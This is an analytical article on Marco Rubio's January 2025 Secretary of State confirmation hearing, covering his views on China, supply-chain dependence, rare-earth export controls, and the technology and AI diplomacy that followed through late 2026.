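# Marco Rubio's January 2025 confirmation hearing: what he said about China and technology

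## What was the hearing, and what did Rubio say about China?

On 15 January 2025 Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as Donald Trump's choice for Secretary of State, the cabinet member who runs American diplomacy. The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent for cabinet appointments. Before the full Senate votes, the committee that oversees the department questions the nominee in a public confirmation hearing. Senators use the hearing to judge the nominee and to get policy statements they can later quote back to the secretary.

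Much of the questioning concerned China. Rubio called the Chinese Communist Party "the most potent and dangerous near-peer adversary this nation has ever confronted", according to CBS News' *Rubio tells Senate committee the "top priority" of State Department will be*. A near-peer adversary is a rival state nearly as powerful as the United States. Rubio also said relations between the United States and China would define the 21st century.

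### The session and the vote

Rubio had sat on the committee for 14 years, from 2011 to 2024, and most of the people questioning him were recent colleagues. He was also a known opponent of Beijing, which sanctioned him twice in 2020. NTD's *6 Takeaways From Rubio's Confirmation Hearing for Secretary of State* (2025) attributes those sanctions to his human rights advocacy. China imposed the first round in July in response to American sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and the second in August in response to American sanctions over Hong Kong.

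The chairman, James Risch of Idaho, opened the hearing at 10:04 a.m., and it ended at 2:51 p.m. Each senator had ten minutes for both their own remarks and Rubio's answers. *The Rubio Recap*, from AS/COA, an organisation concerned with Latin America, gives the number of questioners as 22, while the official record lists 21 senators as present. Rubio would develop a point about China for a minute or two, the next senator would turn to Gaza or Venezuela, and an hour later another would return to China from a different angle. His argument therefore has to be put together from several exchanges.

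Trump had not yet taken office at the time of the hearing, so there was no formal nomination, and the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025) referred to Rubio's "expected nomination". The Senate confirmed Rubio by 99 votes to 0 on 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration. One seat was vacant, and Rubio, still a senator, voted for himself. The vote is weak evidence that senators agreed with him about China, because they were voting on a colleague they knew and thought qualified, and some had disputed his views at the hearing five days earlier.

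### Three layers of the official record

The Senate printed the official record of the hearing as S. Hrg. 119–12. It contains Rubio's views in three forms, which do not all carry the same weight.

Rubio prepared his opening statement in advance, so it shows what he and the incoming administration most wanted to put forward. His spoken answers are less polished and depend on what each senator asked. In them, he often went further than the statement or qualified himself as he spoke. His written answers, also known as questions for the record, respond to questions senators submitted in writing after the hearing. Nominees usually prepare these with help from staff, which makes them more careful and more specific about programmes and policy.

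Press versions of Rubio's spoken words differ slightly. In the near-peer sentence, CBS News has "this nation", while the Washington Examiner's *Marco Rubio scorns 'postwar global order' as 'obsolete' in Senate hearing* has "this country". The difference doesn't affect the meaning, but it is a reason to prefer the printed record for exact quotation.

### The opening statement

The two best-known remarks about China are not in the opening statement. Its main target was American foreign policy since the Cold War.

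In *Opening Statement by Secretary of State-designate Marco Rubio*, Rubio (2025) began by arguing that the international order the United States set out to build after the Second World War served Americans well for decades. Incomes rose, alliances in Europe and Asia brought stability, and there was no third world war. After victory in the Cold War, he said, both American parties came to believe that every nation would join a democratic, Western-led community, and that policy could serve the "liberal world order" in place of the national interest. Rubio called this belief "a dangerous delusion" and blamed it for mass migration and for an "almost religious commitment" to free trade, which he said had weakened the middle class and given rivals control of critical supply chains.

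In a two-sentence passage, Rubio presented China as the main example of a country that had exploited the delusion. He said the West had welcomed the Chinese Communist Party into the global order, and the party had taken the benefits and ignored the obligations. He said its leaders had "lied and cheated and hacked and stolen their way" to superpower status, at the expense of Americans and the Chinese people. He then listed Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang as capitals whose rulers "sow chaos and instability", but did not include Beijing.

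Rubio concluded from this that the post-war order was not only obsolete but "a weapon being used against us". He borrowed the language of Dean Acheson, Secretary of State in the early Cold War, to say that Americans must once again "create a free world out of the chaos". He did not say what rules the new order would have, or how it would bind a country that had ignored the old rules.

Rubio instead offered three tests for the State Department. Before it spent money, funded a programme or pursued a policy, the department would have to show that the step made the country safer, stronger or more prosperous. As he worded it, passing one test was enough. The tests therefore give little help where the aims conflict, as they often do with China. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips to China may make the United States safer while reducing American firms' sales. Rubio did not rank the three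 aims. He did not mention artificial intelligence in the statement.

### The argument about China

Rubio made the near-peer remark in reply to Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska. Ricketts said that Xi Jinping had "vowed to be the world dominating power by 2049", the centenary of the People's Republic, and that the United States should go on the offensive and give up its delusions about its adversary. Xi's stated goal, from the 2017 party congress, is for China to lead the world in national strength and influence by mid-century, so Ricketts's reading was harsh but not absurd. Rubio's long answer, on pages 23 to 25 of the official record, makes a fairly connected case when read with his later answer on the same theme to John Barrasso of Wyoming, on pages 45 and 46.

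Rubio compared China with the Soviet Union, saying the Chinese "have elements that the Soviet Union never possessed". The Soviet Union was a military and ideological rival, but its economy never came close to the American one, and it sold little that Americans needed. China competes in technology, industry, trade, science and diplomacy at once. These differences are the basis for ranking China above every earlier adversary, but the ranking depends on the measure used. It would be hard to defend on nuclear weapons alone, because the Soviet stockpile peaked at about 40,000 warheads, while the Pentagon put China's at a little over 600 in 2024. Rubio's position is stronger as a claim about the range of areas in which China competes and about American reliance on its economy.

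Rubio then said that China's leaders believe the United States is a great power in decline and their own country is on the rise. That belief matters whether or not it is true, because a government that expects its rival to weaken has less reason to compromise and more reason to wait or apply pressure.

In his spoken answers, Rubio put part of the blame on the United States, arguing that American choices had allowed the relationship with China to become unbalanced. This was consistent with his opening statement, in which he criticised Washington's faith in free trade. By his account, China pursued its own interest, as states do, while the United States neglected to do the same.

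Rubio's argument implies that much of the remedy lies at home, in rebuilding industry and securing supplies, and he warned of what would happen within ten years if the country did not change course. This is an unusual emphasis for a future Secretary of State, because the State Department does not run factories or control tariffs or industrial subsidies. If he was right, his own department could supply only part of the remedy, chiefly by working with other governments.

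Rubio's statement about the century is part of the same argument. According to Radio Free Asia's *Rubio says US at risk of relying on China* (2025), he imagined a future history of the period in which Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine would receive "some chapters", while relations between the United States and China would fill "the bulk of that book". He was ranking Russia second to China as a problem while a large war was still going on in Europe. On this view, how the relationship between the United States and China turns out will define the century, but in this comparison Rubio did not predict who would win, or even that the two countries would fight.

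### Living with a rich and powerful China

Later in the day, Rubio said that China would remain a rich and powerful country, that it and the United States would have to deal with each other, and that a war between them would be catastrophic (official record, pp. 88–90). Most news reports passed over this part of his position.

Rubio was similarly realistic about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members trade heavily with China and in several cases depend on American military power to balance it. He argued that Washington should not tell these countries to pick a side, because they might well pick China, which is next door and is their larger trading partner. He thought Washington should instead give them reasons to work with the United States while they keep their ties with Beijing.

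This is mostly consistent with the near-peer language, since a government can want to avoid war and keep talking to a rival precisely because it thinks the rival is extremely dangerous. Rubio combined the two over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. He said that China had to conclude that an invasion would do it too much harm, and that unless something dramatic changed, the United States would have to deal with the problem before the end of the decade. The aim is deterrence, which means keeping the peace by making war unattractive.

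If China gained its position by cheating and ignores its obligations under agreements, it is not obvious what the two governments could usefully agree on, and Rubio did not address this. He also did not say how far Southeast Asian countries could go, for instance in buying Chinese technology, before their refusal to choose sides became a problem for Washington.

### Rand Paul's objection

Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican and long-standing sceptic of sanctions and American intervention abroad, made the sharpest challenge to Rubio's approach. He argued that sanctions seldom change the behaviour of the governments they punish (official record, pp. 52–55). If the United States wants something from China, Paul said, it needs to offer incentives as well.

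Rubio replied that sanctions have other uses. They can deny an adversary resources it could use against the United States, and they can give American negotiators something to trade for concessions.

These are separate defences, and Paul's objection applies to them differently. A measure meant to deny resources can succeed even if the target never changes its mind. On the day of the hearing, for example, the outgoing Biden administration announced further export controls on advanced semiconductors. Such controls work if they slow the training of Chinese military systems. The practical objection to denying resources is that the target may find other suppliers or learn to make the product itself.

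A sanction gives leverage only if the target believes that Washington will lift it in exchange for something, and an offer to lift a sanction is an incentive. On this point Rubio conceded more to Paul than the tone of their exchange suggests. The practical question is whether an administration that imposed sanctions on grounds of principle or security would be willing to trade them away.

Rubio's own case supports Paul's doubts. Beijing had sanctioned him twice, and nothing in his testimony suggests that the sanctions had softened his views. They had, however, created an awkward problem for China's diplomats, because Rubio was about to become their main American counterpart.

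### Reactions

The response in Washington was warm. In a floor speech on 16 January, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that Rubio had "demonstrated his command of international affairs", including on China (Office of Senate Majority Leader John Thune, *Thune Discusses Marco Rubio's Vision for a Safer, More Prosperous America*, 2025). Senator Ricketts's office presented the hearing as support for Ricketts's "all-of-society approach" to competition with China, which includes business and universities as well as government.

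Some of the press coverage was less enthusiastic. PBS's *Marco Rubio testifies at Senate hearing for secretary of state confirmation* contrasted the testimony with Trump's anti-globalist rhetoric. The Washington Examiner described the contest with China as a fight for continued American hegemony. Rubio did not describe it that way, but the description points to a problem in his opening statement. He rejected the post-war order as a burden on the United States, but the alliances and influence he wanted to keep had developed within it, and he did not explain how the country would keep them without it.

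China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded the next day. At a briefing it published as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 16, 2025* (2025), an AFP reporter asked about the near-peer remark and about Taiwan. Guo replied that there was "nothing to hide" about China's goal of giving its people a better life and contributing more to the world. He said the United States should form a "right perception" of China and stop its "illegitimate attacks and smears". He repeated that Taiwan was an internal affair and called on the United States to stop supporting separatists. He did not address the specific charges of cheating, hacking and theft. He was much harsher when asked separately about the new semiconductor controls, accusing the United States of "economic coercion and bullying".

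The tone changed once Rubio had the job. On 21 January, an NBC reporter asked whether China would now drop its sanctions on him. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, replied that China would defend its national interests and that senior Chinese and American officials needed to "maintain contact in an appropriate way" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 21, 2025*, 2025). He did not announce an end to the sanctions, but indicated that talks could go ahead despite them. Three days later, Rubio spoke by phone with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister.

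## What did he say about economic competition and dependence on China?

Rubio made his main economic forecast when Pete Ricketts asked how to explain the contest with China to people in Nebraska. Rubio answered that if the United States stayed on its current course, "in less than 10 years virtually everything that matters to us in life" would depend on "whether China will allow us to have it or not". The quotations are from pages 24 and 25 of the official record, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Nomination of Hon. Marco Rubio to Be U.S. Secretary of State* (2025).

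The forecast is conditional, and its deadline is January 2035. It also concerns more than trade shares, because the word "allow" implies that Beijing could refuse and enforce the refusal. Rubio softened the forecast later that day, when he told David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, that "much of" what Americans rely on would "largely" depend on China.

Rubio gave Ricketts four examples of dependence on China: blood pressure medicine, the films Americans get to watch, critical minerals and electric car batteries. Critical minerals are materials, such as lithium and rare earths, that industry and defence need and cannot easily replace. He said the supply of batteries depended almost entirely on China's willingness to make and export them, wherever the cars were made.

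### The Senate report behind the forecast

Rubio had been working on this argument for years. Four months before the hearing, his Senate office's report *The World China Made* (2024) assessed "Made in China 2025", the plan Beijing published in 2015 to catch up in ten advanced industries. According to the report, China had led in none of these industries a decade earlier but could now credibly claim to lead the world in four: electric vehicles, power generation, shipbuilding and high-speed rail. It had made substantial progress in five more, including semiconductors and biotechnology, but did not yet lead in them. It had fallen short only in agricultural machinery.

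These findings support Rubio's alarm about the trend better than his claim about "virtually everything", since China still trailed in six of the ten industries. But a country can control the supply of a product without leading in technology. Many of the products Americans would miss soonest, such as the ingredients of old generic drugs, are not advanced.

### How the examples hold up

Rubio was right about minerals. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, publishes the standard figures. Its *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share at about 60% of the mining of the rare earths used in magnets, more than 90% of the refining, and almost 95% of permanent magnet production, up from about half two decades ago. These magnets go into car motors, wind turbines and missiles.

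China's share of lithium refining is lower, at roughly 70%. That is towards the bottom of the 60% to 90% range that Charles Pitts, summarising IEA data for the mining magazine *Skillings*, gives for China's refining of lithium, cobalt and rare earths. The trend has favoured Rubio's argument. The IEA found that the top three refining countries' average share across six important minerals rose from about 82% in 2020 to 86% in 2024, and that China supplied most of the growth for every mineral except nickel. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, adds that rare-earth refining outside China is now growing, though from a small base.

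Batteries are nearly as strong an example of dependence on China. China makes about 80% of the world's battery cells and over 90% of the graphite anodes inside them, so a Korean or Japanese company with a factory in Ohio usually still needs Chinese material.

He overstated US dependence on China most when he spoke about medicine. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for American drugs, estimated that about 8% by volume of the active ingredients in US prescription medicines came from China in 2024, against about 35% from India and 18% from the European Union. China's role is larger than its 8% share because Indian manufacturers buy many of their starting chemicals from China. Dependence also varies by drug. In 2018, contamination at one Chinese producer of valsartan, a common blood pressure medicine, forced recalls in many countries. Even so, the figures indicate that the US has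 a varied supply with some weak points and does not need Beijing's permission to fill its prescriptions.

Films don't really belong on the list. Hollywood studios have altered scenes to get their films into Chinese cinemas, which gives Beijing influence over what Americans see. But they do this to reach Chinese customers, and a studio that gives up that market is free to make the films it wants.

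At the hearing, Rubio told Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, that American liquefied natural gas exports had to be "on the table" as leverage over China. A few weeks later, China put a tariff on American gas and stopped buying it for months with little trouble, because several other countries sell the same product. By contrast, nobody outside China could replace its rare-earth refineries within months. A seller's power to cut a buyer off depends not just on market share but on how quickly other producers can expand, how much the buyer has in storage, whether the buyer can get the goods through third countries, and how much the seller loses by refusing to sell.

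### The rare-earth restrictions of 2025

China used its power over rare earths within three months of the hearing. In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The rule applied to buyers in every country, and officials approved licences slowly. China had already banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, to the United States in December 2024.

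The controls hurt carmakers first. ShareSansar's *Investment in Critical Minerals Declines Despite Western Push for Supply Chain Security* quotes the IEA's finding that the controls "forced some automakers to reduce production or temporarily suspend operations". Ford was among them. Chinese magnet makers also lost sales.

In October China added five more rare earths to the rules and extended them to equipment, technology and expertise, according to *Skillings*. It also claimed authority over foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. Salini Krishnan, also writing for *Skillings*, reports an IEA estimate that full enforcement would put about $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the goods that use these materials, not a forecast of losses, but it shows why a small market can have such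 large effects.

Trump and Xi Jinping temporarily settled the dispute when they met in South Korea on 30 October. China paused the October rules for a year. According to the law firm Pillsbury, China also promised general licences, which cover repeated shipments, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite going to American users and their suppliers. In return, Fortune (2025) reported, Washington dropped a threatened 100% tariff, extended a pause on some other tariffs and rolled back an expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies.

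This is fairly good evidence for Rubio's warning. Nine months after he spoke, the United States gave up measures it had adopted or planned, partly to regain access to minerals. It is weaker evidence that China would cut off supplies entirely. China slowed its exports through the April licences but did not stop them, and it paused the broader October rules in exchange for American concessions, which suggests that it valued those rules mainly as a bargaining tool. Such controls also give every buyer a reason to find other suppliers, so they may become less effective over time.

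The settlement remains temporary, and the April 2025 licensing system is still in force. After Trump and Xi met again in May 2026, the White House said Beijing would address shortages of yttrium, scandium and neodymium. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* notes that Washington had dropped its earlier language about China "effectively" eliminating the controls, and interprets the change as implicit acceptance of the licensing system.

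On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on the October rules by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony export ban to 27 January. The ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) links the second extension to a Trump–Xi summit the week before, one of three meetings between them in 2026. Short extensions let China keep threatening to restrict exports while the two sides negotiate.

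A supplier can also cause harm without meaning to coerce anyone. When trouble in the Middle East disrupted sulphur supplies in 2026, China curbed its exports of sulphuric acid, which refiners of copper, lithium and rare earths need. The IEA found that the resulting jump in acid prices raised production costs for several minerals.

### The remedy, and what the State Department did

Rubio set out his remedy most fully in reply to McCormick, who had asked how the administration could "cut off the flow of American capital and technology" that supports China's ambitions (pp. 32–33). Rubio first said that the Commerce Department would handle much of the trade policy, with help from the State Department's economic bureau, and then offered "my views broadly".

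Rubio began with reciprocity, saying that Chinese companies could do as they liked in the United States while American companies could not do the same in China. He said the United States should no longer accept this arrangement, which it had once tolerated for small, poor allies. He did not say whether he wanted China to open its market or the United States to close its own. He also said the country needed domestic or reliable allied capacity in key sectors, though "maybe not every industry". He wanted the United States to compete abroad as well, because China was "scooping up" mineral and port rights, and his examples included Argentina, Chile and Africa.

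Rubio's remarks all related to dependence, but few of them answered McCormick's question about what Washington could deny to China. He talked mostly about what the United States should build or acquire, and he named no specific control on capital or technology.

As secretary, he put most of his visible effort into minerals. On 4 February 2026 he hosted the department's first Critical Minerals Ministerial. Delegations from 54 countries and the European Commission attended, including 43 ministers, according to the department's fact sheet, reprinted by allAfrica. The United States signed 11 new frameworks or memorandums, according to S&P Global's *US signs 11 critical mineral frameworks, MOUs to strengthen supply chain* (2026). Argentina, which Rubio had named at the hearing, was among the partners. He also launched the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE), a coalition for coordinating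 minerals projects. South Korea chaired it first, and the United States took over in July, as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US Leads FORGE Coalition for Critical Mineral Security* (2026).

The largest sum came from elsewhere in the government. Pillsbury describes Project Vault, a minerals reserve with a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank, the largest in the bank's history, and about $2 billion in private capital. A reserve can't replace a refinery, but it gives manufacturers time, which carmakers lacked in 2025.

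The diplomacy closely matches what Rubio said he wanted, but it is much less certain to produce metal. The law firm Clark Hill pointed out in *Multiple International Diplomats to Attend the Inaugural Critical Minerals Ministerial Summit* (2026) that the framework the department asked its guests to sign was explicitly nonbinding. The London think tank Chatham House, in *Trump's critical minerals commitment problem* (2026), called the ministerial the administration's most significant step yet away from Chinese-dominated supply chains, but argued that investors still had to be convinced the policy would last ten years. Global investment in mining and refining critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025, the year of the restrictions. McClelland (2026), in *U.S. defence push hits China minerals snag*, reported that Trump's drive to remove Chinese minerals from defence supply chains by the start of 2027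 was running into the limits of American mining and processing.

### Economists' objections

Rubio was proposing a form of industrial policy, in which a government directs money or protection to chosen industries. Many economists distrust it because officials are bad at predicting which industries will succeed, protected companies lobby to stay protected, and consumers pay more.

China's record gives critics of industrial policy some evidence. Rubio's Senate report lists shipbuilding as one of four successes, but Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur (2019), in *China's Industrial Policy*, found that the subsidies won market share but cost far more than the extra profits they brought Chinese shipbuilders. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes in *Chapter 1 U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025)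 an economy that often makes "far more products than domestic demand can absorb". Rubio's Senate report assesses whether China met its goals and expressly declines to judge whether other policies would have worked better.

Defenders reply that profit is the wrong test. A carmaker saves money by buying the cheapest magnets, but the whole country suffers if the supply stops, so companies left alone will do too little to protect against a cutoff. Defenders add that a dominant producer can lower prices until new rivals fail, which is why the US government has discussed price floors for minerals with its partners. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, 2023) also argues that recent studies are more favorable to such policies than older ones.

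The reply is persuasive for rare earths, where the market is small, the possible damage is large and alternatives take years to build. It is much weaker for goods that many countries make. Rubio accepted that there must be some limit when he said "maybe not every industry", but he didn't say which industries qualified or how much more Americans should pay.

### American money in China

Rubio came closer to McCormick's question in the afternoon, when he spoke with John Cornyn of Texas (pp. 70–71). He told Cornyn that American corporations with factories in China had long been among Beijing's most effective lobbyists in Washington. Cornyn then raised outbound investment, or American money going into foreign companies. Cornyn said he didn't care about more Burger Kings, but wanted companies to disclose investments in Chinese technology with possible military uses. He stressed that he was not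 proposing a ban.

Rubio agreed "absolutely". He said the government should "at a minimum" know whether American money, institutional or individual, was funding activities designed to undermine the country. He gave the example of the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement scheme for federal workers and the armed forces, which he said had put service members' savings into companies building weapons to use against them. In the best-known episode, the plan's board decided to move its international fund to an index that included Chinese companies, but halted the switch in 2020 under pressure from Rubio and the first Trump administration.

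The law already went further than the minimum Rubio endorsed. Thirteen days before the hearing, a Biden administration Treasury Department rule took effect, banning some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI and requiring investors to report others. Neither Rubio nor Cornyn mentioned the rule. Congress had failed to put such limits into statute. The Senate voted 91 to 6 for Cornyn's disclosure proposal in 2023, but the final defence bill omitted it.

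In December 2025, Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act gives the Treasury permanent authority to ban investments or require reports of them, and adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new regulations. Like the earlier rule, the act generally exempts publicly traded shares and index funds, so it would not cover the retirement savings that Rubio used as his example. A separate presidential order from 2020, later amended, bars Americans from buying shares in Chinese military companies that the government has listed.

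## What became of the technology priorities he signalled?

By December 2026 Rubio had been Secretary of State for almost two years. Since 1 May 2025 he had also been acting national security adviser, the White House official who coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. The second post gives him a voice in matters outside the State Department's control, such as which chips American companies may sell to China, though the president and the Commerce Department still make those decisions.

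| Priority | What Rubio signalled in January 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnerships | AUKUS, the defence partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom, is a model for work with allies on technology and supply chains | Pax Silica had at least 25 signatories; AUKUS partners test-launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine | Yes, but few commitments bind anyone |
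| Standards and networks | Compete with China over technical standards and the foreign sales of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company | Washington promoted American AI exports and opposed Huawei, but left some technology forums | Partly |
| Energy for AI | AI needs a large energy supply | Pax Silica covers energy; Rubio signed general nuclear agreements | Partly |
| The department | Every programme must make the country safer, stronger or more prosperous | Rubio reorganised the department and cut its staff | Yes in intention; the results are hard to judge |
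| Chips | Keep sensitive technology from China | Trump allowed sales of two restricted chips; Commerce later tightened other rules | Poorly at first, better by late 2026 |

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest match to the work with allies on technology and supply chains that Rubio had recommended in January 2025. It brings governments together to secure the minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres that AI depends on. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the first seven signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. The AI Opportunity Statement, a 2026 text about wider access to AI, had 35 signatories.

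Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding. Its main attraction is access to American technology, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a reversal of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. That rule would have limited many countries' access to advanced chips through licences and caps. Pax Silica promises trusted partners the whole range of AI technology, so far without licensing requirements. This resembles the approach Rubio recommended for Southeast Asia at the hearing. Carnegie also warned that the time for American technology to be a credible alternative was shrinking, because the United Arab Emirates was working with China on AI and India wanted its own systems.

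Membership doesn't fully match the supply chain. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, lists Taiwan only as a guest, although Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.

In mid-November 2026 a smaller group of governments went further on security by signing the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to do more against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). More than twice as many governments had joined Pax Silica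 by August, possibly because a promise to invest in technology demands less of them than a promise to police it.

China objected anyway. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle" and accused it of blockading the AI supply chain. "Blockading" is a strong description of five working groups, though they could lead to restrictions later.

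The initiative has also met resistance in the Philippines, a partner country. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people protested there against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

It is unclear how much of this is Rubio's own work. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, has led the project. At the launch, the State Department claimed that Trump and Rubio had understood "earlier than anyone" that AI was the new backbone of economic power, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. This claim is generous to Rubio, whose opening statement eleven months earlier did not mention AI.

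### AUKUS Pillar II

Pillar II is the part of the AUKUS defence partnership in which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States share advanced technology such as AI, quantum computing and undersea drones. Its future looked uncertain in mid-2025, when the Pentagon began reviewing all of AUKUS. Trump endorsed the partnership that October.

The most concrete result came on 13 September 2026 at a British test range in Scotland, when the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine *Excalibur* launched an inert American Mk 48 torpedo (Rafidiarimanda, 2026, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*). The trial was a proof of concept to test whether the torpedo and the submarine could work together, and was some way from a usable weapon.

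Other spending has been small. In July, Australia's defence department gave $6.2 million to three companies under a maritime innovation challenge, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026). Shephard's *Five years on* suggests that the next priorities are likely to be shared payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare. These are closer to naval equipment than to the AI and quantum work that made Pillar II sound ambitious.

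Two research institutes reached similar conclusions. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, credits Pillar II with important mechanisms for cooperation but says people will judge it by what it delivers. In *AUKUS Turns Five*, Edel (2026) wrote that the wider partnership had built "the scaffolding for deterrence" and now had to show that it could bear weight.

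The State Department influences this work mainly through its control of arms export licences. An exemption that frees Australia and Britain from needing most of those licences took effect in September 2024, before Rubio became secretary of state. Navies and defence ministries have done most of the work since.

### Standards, networks and AI exports

In February 2025 Rubio visited Costa Rica and praised its government for keeping Huawei out of the country's 5G mobile network.

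In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Rubio signed as acting national security adviser along with two White House technology officials. It called for exporting American AI to allies and doing more to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that write technical standards and AI rules. An executive order issued the same day created a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. The Commerce Department runs the programme, but the order assigned a group chaired by the Secretary of State to coordinate government finance for it.

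Rubio also opposed some foreign technology rules unrelated to China. In February 2026 he told American diplomats to lobby against "data sovereignty" laws, which require companies to store citizens' data inside the country. American cloud and AI companies would benefit if the lobbying succeeded, but the lobbying may also irritate the governments Washington wants as partners, several of which see dependence on American providers as a risk.

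The administration's record in international bodies is mixed. In January 2026, after a State Department review he had ordered, Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations. They included the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps poorer countries improve their cybersecurity. At the end of 2026, the United States is also due to leave UNESCO, which has its own recommendations on AI ethics.

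None of those three bodies sets the standards that let different companies' network equipment work together. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where China has pushed its own telecoms standards, was not on the withdrawal list. The withdrawals therefore do limited damage to the US position in the contest over standards. They do more harm to the US effort to win over developing countries, which buy much of Huawei's equipment, including its Safe City surveillance systems.

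### Energy for AI

At the hearing Rubio said that AI needs a large supply of energy, but later diplomacy has mostly treated energy as one part of a larger package. Pax Silica covers it alongside minerals and chips. In July 2025, Rubio signed civil nuclear cooperation agreements with Malaysia and Bahrain. They were not specific to AI and will do little for data centres this decade, because new reactors usually take a decade or more to plan and build.

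### The department itself

Rubio has had more control over his own department than over anything else in the table. In April 2025 he announced a reorganisation, arguing that the department had become too bloated to do its job in an era of great power competition. On 11 July the department laid off 1,353 people in the United States (1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers). Others left voluntarily.

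The changes split responsibility for technology between two bureaus. The Biden administration had created the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in 2022 to handle cybersecurity, networks and digital rules together, and it had reported to the deputy secretary. Rubio had it report instead to the under secretary for economic affairs, the post Helberg has held since October 2025. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats, on the arms control side of the department, took on cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI.

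Putting one senior official in charge of both selling American technology and securing supplies is reasonable if those are the main aims, and Pax Silica grew quickly under that arrangement. The drawback is that different parts of the department now handle commercial and security questions, although a Huawei contract raises both. The layoffs also removed experienced people just as the department was taking on more technology work.

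Diplomats also use AI in their own work. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, drafts, translates and summarises documents. In June 2025 the department planned to use it to help select members of the panels that evaluate Foreign Service officers for promotion.

### Selling chips to China

Later events differed most from the tone of the hearing in the area of chips. Rubio had proposed no specific control in his spoken answers, so there is no promise to hold him to, but what followed is hard to reconcile with a policy of denying resources to an adversary.

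In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had published in the Federal Register on the day of Rubio's hearing. Critics thought the rule insulted friendly countries and would push them towards Chinese suppliers. Rubio had made a similar argument about not forcing countries to choose.

Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to sell to China under earlier limits. In April 2025 the administration required licences for it, which stopped sales. In July it reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case the following month.

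Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Opponents replied that China would use the American chips to train better models while continuing to build its own chips. China's reluctance to buy gives the opponents' argument some support, because it suggests that Beijing did not intend to stay dependent.

Trump and the Commerce Department made these decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Rubio was among the advisers who had persuaded Trump not to offer Xi access to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and more powerful line of chips. This report is the best evidence of Rubio's own position. If it is right, he privately resisted the most serious concession, but it does not show what he advised on the H200 a month later.

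By late 2026 policy was tightening again. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Tang (2026) explained in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements because of the risk of diversion.

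The new rule complicates Rubio's diplomacy. Singapore faced extra licensing within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration as a trusted partner. Four of the five countries belong to ASEAN, which Rubio had said Washington should attract rather than pressure. The rule also came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi.

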